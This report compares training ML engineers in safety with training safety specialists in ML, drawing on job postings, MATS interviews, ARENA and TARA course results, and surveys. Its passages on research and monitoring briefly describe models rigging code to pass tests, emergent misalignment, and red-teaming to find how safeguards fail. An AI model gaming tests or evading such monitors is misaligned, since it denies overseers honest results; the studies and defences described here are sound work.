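# Staffing AI safety work: machine learning engineers trained in safety, or safety specialists trained in machine learning

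## The two routes and what safety staff do

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. Much of this work happens at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It draws on two kinds of knowledge that few people have together. One is machine learning (ML), which is building programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The other is safety, which is knowing how a system can do damage and what makes that damage less likely.

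A company that is short of people skilled in both machine learning (ML) and safety can take one of two routes. It can teach safety to ML engineers, meaning people whose main skill is building, training or running ML models. Or it can teach ML to safety specialists, meaning people whose main skill is finding and reducing the ways a system can cause harm. No known study compares the two routes directly, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from AI companies, training programmes and older fields that faced a similar choice (software security, nuclear power and spaceflight).

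### Three kinds of safety specialist

At least three occupations fall under "safety specialist", and they start at very different distances from ML.

An alignment researcher studies how AI systems come to pursue aims their makers did not intend. Most of the experiments consist of training models and observing what they do, so many alignment researchers are already partly ML engineers, and the two routes are nearly the same in this field. Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer in alignment science listed significant software, ML or research engineering experience but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research.

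A safety engineer has learned hazard analysis and assurance in a field such as aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the usual procedure as identifying hazards, assessing and controlling the risk from each, setting an acceptable level of risk and documenting the results, from early development until the system goes out of service. Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety this training covers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that AI safety research extends older engineering work on safety. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy and unusual data, a familiar problem in reliability engineering. But the review's search ended in November 2023 and left out most unreviewed work, where a lot of alignment research appears. *What Is AI Safety?*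 (2025) argues instead that defining the field as safety engineering applied to AI excludes projects that belong in it.

A threat expert knows a field where AI could help an attacker, such as biology or computer security. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* posting, for someone who tests whether models give dangerous biological help, asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and "enough technical fluency" to work with engineers. An ML engineer can't get that experience from a short course, but a biologist may need fairly little ML. Other jobs draw more on both fields. One Anthropic role asks for cybersecurity expertise and interest or experience in training safe models, and includes building the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and reward.

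So the comparison may come out differently for each occupation, and a result about biologists does not carry over to aviation safety engineers.

### Four kinds of work

What people need to learn also depends on the job. Safety work at a company that develops models falls roughly into research, implementation, evaluation of dangerous abilities, and assurance.

Safety researchers explore and test new safety methods. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then gave all three the same kind of later training to see whether the early difference would last. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) rewrote training prompts to ask outright for the unwanted behaviour,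 for instance telling a model to rig its code so that it passes the tests. Models trained this way picked up less of the behaviour. Both projects address alignment questions, but most of the work in them is machine learning.

Implementation puts safety methods into the models and products a company ships. One example is the activation probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request to flag requests that look harmful. It adds little computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway. Earlier research had found probes promising, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to make them work for Google's own model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have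 raised training costs more than tenfold, so they instead changed the probe's design to pick out a harmful passage even in a very long text. They also used a full language model to classify the fewer than one in ten cases where the probe's result was uncertain. Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

Anthropic did similar work on its own misuse filter. The first version increased the computation needed by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer one adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% fewer than its predecessor. An ML engineer clearly starts with an advantage on tasks like these. But a request to attack a network can look almost the same as a request to defend one, so someone who knows security has to decide which requests the filter should refuse.

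Evaluation measures whether a model has dangerous abilities. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. At OpenAI, the biosafety specialist does much of the work of turning this kind of threshold into a test, shaping the questions and scenarios and deciding what counts as success. Not every company divides the work this way. In a posting for risk assessment, Google DeepMind puts general judgement about future risks above specialist knowledge of any one domain, and seeks extensive research experience with deep learning.

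Assurance means arguing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case, and AI companies have borrowed the term. The work can go wrong in ordinary ways. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

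A careful social scientist with no ML background could have caught most of those faults. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and making that objection requires some knowledge of how AI research works.

Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that safety cases written by alignment researchers rely mostly on tests of a finished model. They point out that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step in the safety argument. If they are right, a company that teaches its ML engineers to write safety cases at the end of a project has left out most of the skill, which is the habit of considering safety throughout development. That habit may be harder to teach. Interview studies cited in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025)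 found practitioners reluctant to fit hazard analysis into fast, exploratory projects without more incentives and management support.

### What "better" could mean

A route could be better because it takes fewer months of training, more people are available to take it, its graduates do better work, or they stay in safety work. A company gets little from an engineer who learns safety and goes back to product development within a year.

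The last criterion is the ability to challenge a release. This requires knowledge, because staff have to recognize a flaw before they can object to it. It also requires independence, which here means reporting to someone other than the manager whose schedule their objection could delay. Neither kind of training provides independence, so the company has to provide it through its reporting lines.

These criteria can pull apart even in a very simple case. The numbers below are invented.

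| Invented example | ML engineers learning safety | Safety specialists learning ML |
|---|---|---|
| Months of training | 3 | 12 |
| People willing to start | 40 | 200 |
| Share who reach the standard | 50% | 25% |
| People ready after one year | 20 | 50 |
| Months of training paid for, per person ready | 6 | 48 |

The first route takes a quarter of the time and costs an eighth as much per person ready, but it can supply only 20 people. A company that needs 15 should therefore take it, while one that needs 40 cannot fill all its posts that way. The deciding figure is the number of people willing to start, since there may be many ML engineers but few who would leave their present work for safety. If the two routes' figures for willingness, 40 and 200, were swapped, the first route would be better on every row. Course length is the easiest of these figures to find out, but by itself it does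 little to settle which route a company should choose.

### What each side does not know

Both routes assume that the people taking them have something to learn. The most direct evidence for this is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. About two thirds were academic researchers and 16% worked in industry. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ML concepts and four AI safety concepts on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

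One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping themselves running, whatever their final goal is. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name; among academics, the figure was 70%. (The share who knew it well or fairly well was 21%, which Field's abstract incorrectly gives as the share who had heard of it.) The share who had never heard of the concept or had only heard its name was 58% for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem.

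The gap in the other direction was smaller. Safety researchers reported slightly less familiarity with ML, especially with harder concepts such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Only 9.3% of the respondents, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the finding about their knowledge of ML is little better than anecdotal. The finding about the other respondents is more reliable. Field notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true share of ML researchers who do not know these ideas is probably higher than in the survey.

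The survey also relied on people rating their own knowledge of terms, and someone unfamiliar with a term may still be able to do the work. Some 43% of these experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this in their jobs. All four safety terms came from alignment, and the survey had no questions on hazard analysis or biology, so it bears on only one of the three kinds of specialist.

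Survey respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, against 41% of the rest. Learning the concepts may not have caused the concern, since people who are already worried also read about the subject. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a course could do, but the survey doesn't show that ML engineers who learn the concepts will come to care about the problem.

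### Why staff already in post are a poor guide

Comparing how well current safety staff from each background do their jobs is an unreliable way to compare the routes, because these staff are not a random sample of people with that background. They chose the field, and then employers hired them.

Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* posting applies both filters. It asks for at least four years of experience in ML or research engineering, and for people who are "worried about misuse risks of AI systems". Whoever gets that job is an unusual ML engineer who cared about safety before any training began. If such people turn out to be excellent, that would be little evidence of how well ordinary ML engineers would do if a company sent them on a safety course.

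The same goes for the other route. If a company hires only biologists who pass its coding test, its biologists will code acceptably, and comparing them with their ML colleagues will make the second route look easy. The data will leave out the biologists who studied for a year and failed. Selection also weakens correlations among the people selected, an effect known as range restriction, which matters for the fellowship data from MATS. Most of Field's ten or so safety researchers had also been selected, since they came from a safety fellowship.

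A fair comparison would start before the filters, with ML engineers and safety specialists who had not yet moved into AI safety. Researchers would teach each group what it lacked, then give everyone the same tasks, with graders who did not know which group each person came from. They would also have to count the people who dropped out.

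## Whom AI companies hire for safety work

AI companies have had to hire without any such comparison. Judging by their job advertisements and interviews with hiring managers, they mostly want strong engineers for technical safety jobs and are willing to let many of them learn about safety on the job. The main exceptions are jobs that need knowledge of weapons or experience attacking AI systems.

### How engineers came to be in demand

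*ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) describes what safety teams were looking for in applicants. An engineer at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, wrote it for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Applicants needed a technical degree or similar experience, enough software skill to pass a Google interview, and an interest in AI safety. Some jobs required no ML. For the rest, a good software engineer could expect to spend at least 200 hours learning to implement and debug ML algorithms, and did not need to study safety during that time.

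The guide's example was Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong software engineer with only basic knowledge of ML. He asked for advice from Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team. Ziegler and a housemate spent about six weeks studying deep reinforcement learning full-time, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward. They read 20 to 30 papers and wrote their own versions of a handful of algorithms, spending two to ten days on each and testing them on simple control problems and Atari games. OpenAI then hired Ziegler as an ML engineer on the safety team.

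Ziegler was not a specialist in ML or safety at the start, and seems to have needed six weeks of ML study and very little safety study to get the job. This is a single case, and a careers guide is unlikely to feature someone who studied for six weeks and didn't get a job. The head of the team had also advised Ziegler, which most applicants can't arrange.

Demand for engineers had grown by 2021. In *AI safety needs great engineers*, Andy Jones (2021) wrote that a shortage of engineers was limiting safety work at Anthropic and several other organisations. Jones attributed the change to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, people worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Jones thought GPT-3 might already have some of the problems of future systems, which would let researchers experiment on them.

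But experiments on a model of that size need a great deal of custom software. Jones put the projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle code on that scale. In an older kind of laboratory, researchers made a rough prototype and engineers tidied it up afterwards. For these projects, even the prototype took serious engineering, so a safety team without engineers could not get started. Jones said that anyone who could add a feature to a major ML library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work should apply.

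Readers objected on several grounds. One self-taught programmer described four frustrating years of trying to enter the field. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had recently received 500 applications for 30 places on an ML course and had turned away many people it thought promising. Redwood's figures are compatible with what Jones wrote, because Anthropic wanted people who could already do the work and Redwood's applicants wanted to learn it. But they do suggest that plenty of people were willing to start, and that the field was short of people who had reached the standard and of places to train the others. Anthropic also required staff to work in person, which kept at least one experienced engineer with a child at home from applying.

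Another commenter objected to the second half of Jones's self-test, which asked for engineers' thoughts on AI and the future. The commenter argued that in an interview this question would favour fluent talkers, including people other technology companies had rejected because they could not code. Someone replying for Anthropic said that engineers were only meant to ask themselves the question. But a company that wants engineers who care about safety still has to find out whether they do, and applicants have a strong incentive to say yes.

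Another commenter asked why anyone should expect this work to reduce risk on balance, given the argument over whether OpenAI had increased it. Jones's case for engineers doesn't settle this, because the skill needed for safety experiments also helps a company build more capable models, and an engineer can move from safety work to capabilities work.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has since carried out two rounds of interviews about what employers need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a pseudonym), Carson Jones and colleagues (2024), is based on the first round, 31 interviews held in the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between 30 minutes and two hours each. The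 team published what it took to be the consensus, mostly without saying how many people held each view.

The study sorts people into three types. An iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to decide what to try next. A connector links experiments to theory and comes up with new lines of research. An amplifier knows enough to follow the technical work but is most useful for managing people and projects and explaining the work to others.

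Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced iterators with a strong background in ML, because they had more experiments waiting than people to run them. They also required very strong software skills for almost every job, since many developers would struggle to work in a codebase as large as theirs. Few employers wanted connectors without a strong record of good ideas. Small organisations had usually formed around one connector and did not need another. Yet many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to become connectors.

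Iterators can come from outside the field. Nearly all of them had first proved themselves elsewhere, often as engineers, though yams and colleagues warn that a recruit from the general labour market may need six months or more of further training, much longer than Ziegler's six weeks. They think connectors are nearly impossible to recruit from outside, because the best preparation for reasoning about AI safety is to have spent a long time doing it. So companies can train engineers to be useful junior researchers fairly quickly, but this is a poor way to get people who decide what to research. These are different jobs, and the study does not compare two routes into either one.

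Amplifiers were in demand at safety organisations with roughly 10 to 30 staff. Several of these employers had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They therefore preferred people who worked well with others and were somewhat familiar with AI safety over people with firm opinions about strategy who might not go along with the existing leadership. This preference is reasonable when hiring a project manager, but if AI companies chose their safety staff in the same way, they might well end up with people less inclined to challenge a release.

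### Why companies fill implementation jobs from within

John Teichman of MATS conducted the second round of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also trains the kind of people it was asking about, so it has good access to employers and some stake in their answers.

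The study's main finding is that safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Each can supervise only a few people well, so employers look for recruits who need little help. The study also found that research and implementation are separate jobs at the companies developing the most capable models. Implementers have to improve safety without making the product worse in other ways, but a change that reduces harmful answers may also make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Some problems appear only during implementation. For example, Google redesigned its activation probes, which had worked on short prompts but failed on long ones.

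According to MATS, nobody can study implementation properly from outside these companies, and the work requires senior software skills, usually gained over years in industry. Companies therefore fill these jobs mostly with their own engineers, who already know the systems and the standard code must meet before it ships.

The shortage of supervisors gives them another reason, because it means that they can't afford many hiring mistakes. The evidence they trust most is to have worked with the candidate, or to have a strong recommendation from a colleague who has. Engineers moving from another team in the same company come with that evidence. Outsiders usually don't. (Some larger organisations had people free to supervise but could not get approval for more posts.)

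Fellowships are partly meant to give employers more time to assess candidates, but three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Fellows also don't usually get to practise on a large production codebase. Employers told Teichman that ordinary academic references weren't much use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". They suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, and that programmes let fellows contribute to a large shared codebase as they would at a company. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, but fellows would have to give up most of their research. Currently, fellows who have special expertise, for instance in evaluating language models, or who are strongly committed to the mission are more likely to get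 a research job than an implementation job.

In practice, companies have filled implementation jobs by teaching safety to engineers. This is decent evidence about cost and convenience but much weaker evidence about quality, because a company that has never put a retrained safety specialist in one of these jobs cannot compare the two. The interviews also suggest that an ML course would cover only part of what such a specialist has to learn. Employers valued that kind of training, but they complained about people who could not navigate a large codebase or coordinate with other teams.

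### What employers expect from automation

By the time of the second study, some teams at the leading companies said that their processes had "completely changed" within three years because of AI tools, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than junior engineers because they noticed poor design in the generated code and told the agent how to fix it, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite.

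The employers expected this to go further within two to five years, with less demand for junior staff who carry out someone else's technical plans and more for people who have good judgement about which research is worth doing and can direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments.

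These are expectations, and there is little evidence of how well earlier ones held up. In 2024 yams and colleagues found that their interviewees' predictions did not consistently agree. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, though the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. Tests of how well AI agents do safety work by themselves, described in a later case, are a more reliable guide than managers' predictions.

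If the employers are right, coding agents could favour either route. A biologist who can have an agent write the code needs to learn less ML, which would shorten the second route. But someone still has to notice when the code is bad, and on this evidence that takes years of experience, which would favour people who are already engineers. The biologist would do best in jobs where mistakes in the code are easy to spot from the results.

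### Where safety staff sit

Many of OpenAI's safety teams belong to an organisation called Safety Systems, but much of their work is part of model training. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that works on pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The team's researchers look for unsafe behaviour as it first emerges, choose training data to make such behaviour less likely, and change what the training process rewards. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes another team, which turns real incidents into training exercises for AI agents and works with the model-building teams to include the results in large training runs.

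Other teams in Safety Systems are less directly involved in building models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a job attacking the company's systems to find out how safety measures fail. The Preparedness team, described in OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, tracks the most extreme threats and sets targets for the safeguards against them. The biosafety specialist works outside Safety Systems, in a group that investigates abuse.

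In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The company presented this as bringing safety closer to the rest of its research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever and Leike were distinguished ML researchers who had made safety their work, so more training in either field would hardly have helped. Leike's complaint was about priorities, which bear on independence, the subject of the NASA case.

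Anthropic also mixes the two kinds of team. Its Safeguards Research team, which works on the protections models need before release, is part of the larger Alignment Science team, according to Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Safeguards Research*. Its Finetuning Alignment team works on making models more truthful, according to *Research Scientist / Engineer, Honesty* (2026). Finetuning is further training that adjusts an existing model's behavior, so the people responsible for this safety property also train the model.

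In 2018 Google had both arrangements in separate organisations. DeepMind was hiring engineers for a Technical AGI Safety team and for another team on robustness, while Google AI had no dedicated safety team and spread related work among its research groups, 80,000 Hours reported. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. In one example of how the two sides now work together, researchers developed activation probes, a safety method, on Gemini, and the company then put them into the product.

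### What the advertisements ask for

OpenAI has also advertised for a *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* to build internal tools, for instance for staff who label data and review cases where a model handled a vulnerable user badly. Its *Researcher - Robustness & Safety Training* posting is for research on making models behave safely and resist attack. The table lists these with other postings from the three companies. In it, red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and adversarial ML is the study of attacks on ML models.

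| Job advertised | ML or engineering background | Safety or threat background |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, pretraining safety | Developing or scaling models at the pretraining stage | None listed |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Research engineering, ML engineering, quantitative research or applied model research | None needed |
| OpenAI, safety engineering | 5+ years of engineering; ML experience not required | None listed |
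| OpenAI, misalignment research | Fluency in modern ML; at ease in large codebases | 4+ years in AI red-teaming, security research, adversarial ML or a related field |
| OpenAI, robustness and safety training | Deep understanding of deep learning research, strong engineering skills, or both | 4+ years in AI safety |
| OpenAI, biosafety red-teaming | Enough technical fluency to work with engineers | 8+ years with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
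| Anthropic, alignment science | Significant software, ML or research engineering | Some familiarity with technical safety research |
| Anthropic, safeguards | 4+ years in ML or research engineering | Worry about misuse of AI |
| Google DeepMind, risk assessment | Extensive research experience with deep learning | Judgement about future risks, ahead of expertise in one domain |

The agent safety posting is the clearest example of hiring machine learning engineers and training them in safety. In it, OpenAI says it welcomes people who have only recently come to see safety as important. The biosafety job comes closest to hiring safety specialists and training them in machine learning, though OpenAI lists experience evaluating AI models as only nice to have.

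The two postings that ask for four years of safety work fit neither route well. Red-teaming AI models and training them to resist attack are ML work, so these applicants would already have learned both ML and safety elsewhere. Nothing in the table calls for a safety engineer's skills in hazard analysis or assurance.

Pay differs too. OpenAI offers the biosafety specialist $158,400 to $320,000 a year and the agent safety researcher $380,000 to $500,000, plus shares in the company for both. A company could therefore give a biologist much more training time for the same money. However, the biosafety specialist's pay range overlaps with those for other engineers, such as the safety engineering job, which pays $185,000 to $385,000.

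Advertisements describe the candidates employers hope for. OpenAI introduces most of these items with the words "You might thrive in this role if you", so it can hire someone who lacks a few of them. Advertisements also cover only the jobs that a company is trying to fill from outside. If MATS is right that most implementation jobs go to a company's own engineers, the table understates how many safety staff came in by the first route.

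### What the White House Accord asks for

Six companies now have a deadline for some of this hiring. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

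On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later.

Neither the Accord's terms nor the new deadlines specify what the staff should know. The clause on the internal team, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), requires the team to "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and to see that any problems are fixed. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text sets no qualifications, independence test or method for auditors. A company could staff the internal team with ML engineers, safety engineers or people it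 already employs. Many developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Most of the jobs in the table are for people who build or attack systems, rather than for assurance, which means checking that other people's controls work. An engineer from one of those jobs would know how the controls operate, but might well have no training in judging whether the evidence that they work is good enough. Outside auditors may face a stricter test before internal teams do, since California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

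## ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning to people entering AI safety

Companies can teach safety to their own engineers, but people outside those companies who want to work on AI safety usually have to learn machine learning elsewhere. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London for them. It covers participants' travel, housing and meals but doesn't pay them. ARENA had run the course eight times by the summer of 2026 and scheduled a ninth for October and November (ARENA, 2026).

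ARENA is the clearest example of teaching ML to people already committed to safety, but most of those who finished its summer 2026 course were not safety specialists. Of the 26, eight came from AI safety work or fellowships and one from cybersecurity, while most of the others were students or academics in other fields. ARENA (2026) asked for applicants who "genuinely care about AI safety", already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. The results are therefore a poor guide to how long a biologist who has never programmed would need to learn ML.

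### What participants build

Most days begin with a lecture, after which participants work through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand.

The first week is optional, but all except two people took it in summer 2026. Participants learn PyTorch, a standard software library for ML, and use it to build and train small neural networks, including types designed for images. They also study backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each number inside a network to reduce its errors.

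In week two, participants build a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and write their own version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They then study interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside such models. In one exercise, they replicate a paper on how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", tracing which parts of the network lead to the answer "Mary". They also train linear probes, a simple version of the activation probes that Google put into Gemini. Some participants said they got through only about half of the week's material.

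Week three covers reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Participants build agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each possible action will bring, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, in small steps. Participants then use PPO to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. Daniel Ziegler taught himself similar material in about six weeks before joining OpenAI.

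The fourth week is about evaluation. Participants consider how a model could cause harm, use a language model to help write a multiple-choice test for it, and run the test on current models with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. They also build an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks. In the last week they do a short research project, usually replicating or extending a published paper, and hear career talks.

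Most of the course is ML, and even the weeks on interpretability and evaluation consist largely of writing code. The course includes some threat modelling but no training in the hazard analysis that safety engineers do. It also gives little practice with large codebases, one of the gaps employers complained about to MATS. Participants most often asked ARENA to add lessons on working with coding agents, red-teaming, supervising more capable AI systems, and AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI could do if it tried to cause harm.

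### Results by self-rating

For the summer 2026 course, ARENA received 571 applications, about twice as many as for the September 2025 course. It selected 35 people (30 according to the source report's summary). Of these, 27 started and one left partway through. Twelve of the 26 who finished had doctorates or were working towards them, in fields as far from AI as epidemiology and particle physics.

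Participants rated their own skills before the course and on the last day, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table shows the average ratings alongside those ARENA reported for September 2025 and January 2026.

| | September 2025 | January 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Software engineers on arrival | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Holding or pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
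| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evaluation, before and after | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn it all alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The estimate of 9.6 weeks is the sum of participants' estimates for the four taught weeks, so it leaves out the final project. Participants thought the course was a little over twice as fast as studying alone. They thought it saved the most time on reinforcement learning, which would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone, and the least on evaluation, which would have taken 1.3 weeks. Evaluation is the subject closest to safety work, and participants felt they could have learned a good deal of it by themselves.

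These are all people's opinions of their own progress, and they depend a lot on the question. In the summer of 2026, participants' average rating for reinforcement learning overall rose by three points, while their confidence that they could build a PPO agent rose by 4.7, from 2.9 to 7.6. They had just built one with detailed instructions and an assistant nearby, and ARENA did not report testing whether they could do it again without help.

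It is also unclear whether the self-ratings overstate or understate progress. Some participants in September 2025 thought the ratings understated their progress, because at the start they hadn't realized how much they had to learn. In the summer of 2026, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, but a sizeable minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate the improvement. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could presumably set an ML exercise at the start and end of the course.

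The groups with more software engineers did not consistently finish with higher ratings, which suggests that engineers did not learn this material much faster than other people. The January 2026 group had seven engineers and finished with the highest ratings, but the September 2025 group had six and finished with the lowest. The summer group had only one and came in between. Three groups this small could easily hide a moderate difference, and most of the engineers were general software engineers, not people who already built ML models. Still, these results show no sign that academics from other fields struggle to keep up once they have passed the coding test.

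### Jobs and the missing comparison

When the summer course ended, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not get them the jobs, though it may have prepared them for the work. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course. Eight more were applying for safety jobs, and five planned to.

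ARENA reported similar results for earlier courses. No participants had confirmed jobs at the end of the January 2026 course, and four did in September 2025. On the course before that, eight had confirmed offers, but most already had them when they arrived. In 2024, four participants had full-time safety jobs by the end of the course.

Few people find a new job during a five-week course, so it would be more useful to know where participants were working a year or two later. ARENA names several organisations that have hired its former participants, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but its reports on the last three courses don't give later employment figures for earlier groups.

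Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes, including ARENA, and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and any similar group. Since these programmes choose people who are already keen and able, many of them might have entered AI safety anyway.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were only just accepted with those who only just missed out. Selection scores are imprecise, so people close to the cut-off should be similar, and public career profiles would show who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Some commenters objected that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's value, and this comparison would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are the most likely to have found safety jobs without help. Borderline candidates are probably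 the relevant group for a company deciding whether to train a few more people.

One course would be too small for such a study. Suppose 40% of the near-misses found safety jobs and the study followed 30 people in each group. The course would have to raise that figure to about 75% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Pooling eight courses of the same size would lower the required figure to about 53%, which is a more plausible result for five weeks of training.

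### The same material on Saturdays

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches part of ARENA's material to people who can't take five weeks off work or study. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on 14 Saturdays and studied for about three and a half hours during most weeks. The course left out reinforcement learning because there wasn't time for it.

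TARA accepted 21 of its 46 applicants without interviews, whereas ARENA accepted about 6% in the summer of 2026. Even so, 19 of the 21 finished. Each had paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which TARA returned with a small bonus to those who attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. On average, participants estimated their chance of finishing the material alone at 41.8%. One ARENA participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation, more than speed. A company could provide much of that by giving staff protected time to study together.

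TARA cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, partly because its venues were free and its organisers were volunteers. ARENA is far more expensive because it houses and feeds its participants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists one grant to ARENA of £817,200. If that paid for three courses of 28 people, it would come to nearly £10,000 per person.

Unlike ARENA, TARA has published a later figure. Nine of the 15 graduates from 2025 that it tracked had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year (TARA, 2026). If all 15 came from the first course, which had 19 graduates, the share for the whole course is between 47% and 68%, depending on how many of the other four did the same. The figure includes fellowships, which are often more training, and it has no comparison group either.

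### Courses that teach safety instead

Some courses are for people who already know some ML or are studying it, though no known course for working ML engineers has published outcome figures. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* takes 75 minutes. It covers, among other things, why an AI might pursue subgoals its makers did not intend, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence that most of the experts in Field's survey did not know. An ML engineer could fill that gap in an afternoon, but designing a good safety test takes much more than knowing the idea.

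Harvard's AI safety class, CS 2881r, goes much further. According to *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, students began by replicating a paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others too. ARENA added exercises on the same subject in 2026. People learning safety and people learning ML therefore do much the same work, at least when the safety topic is alignment.

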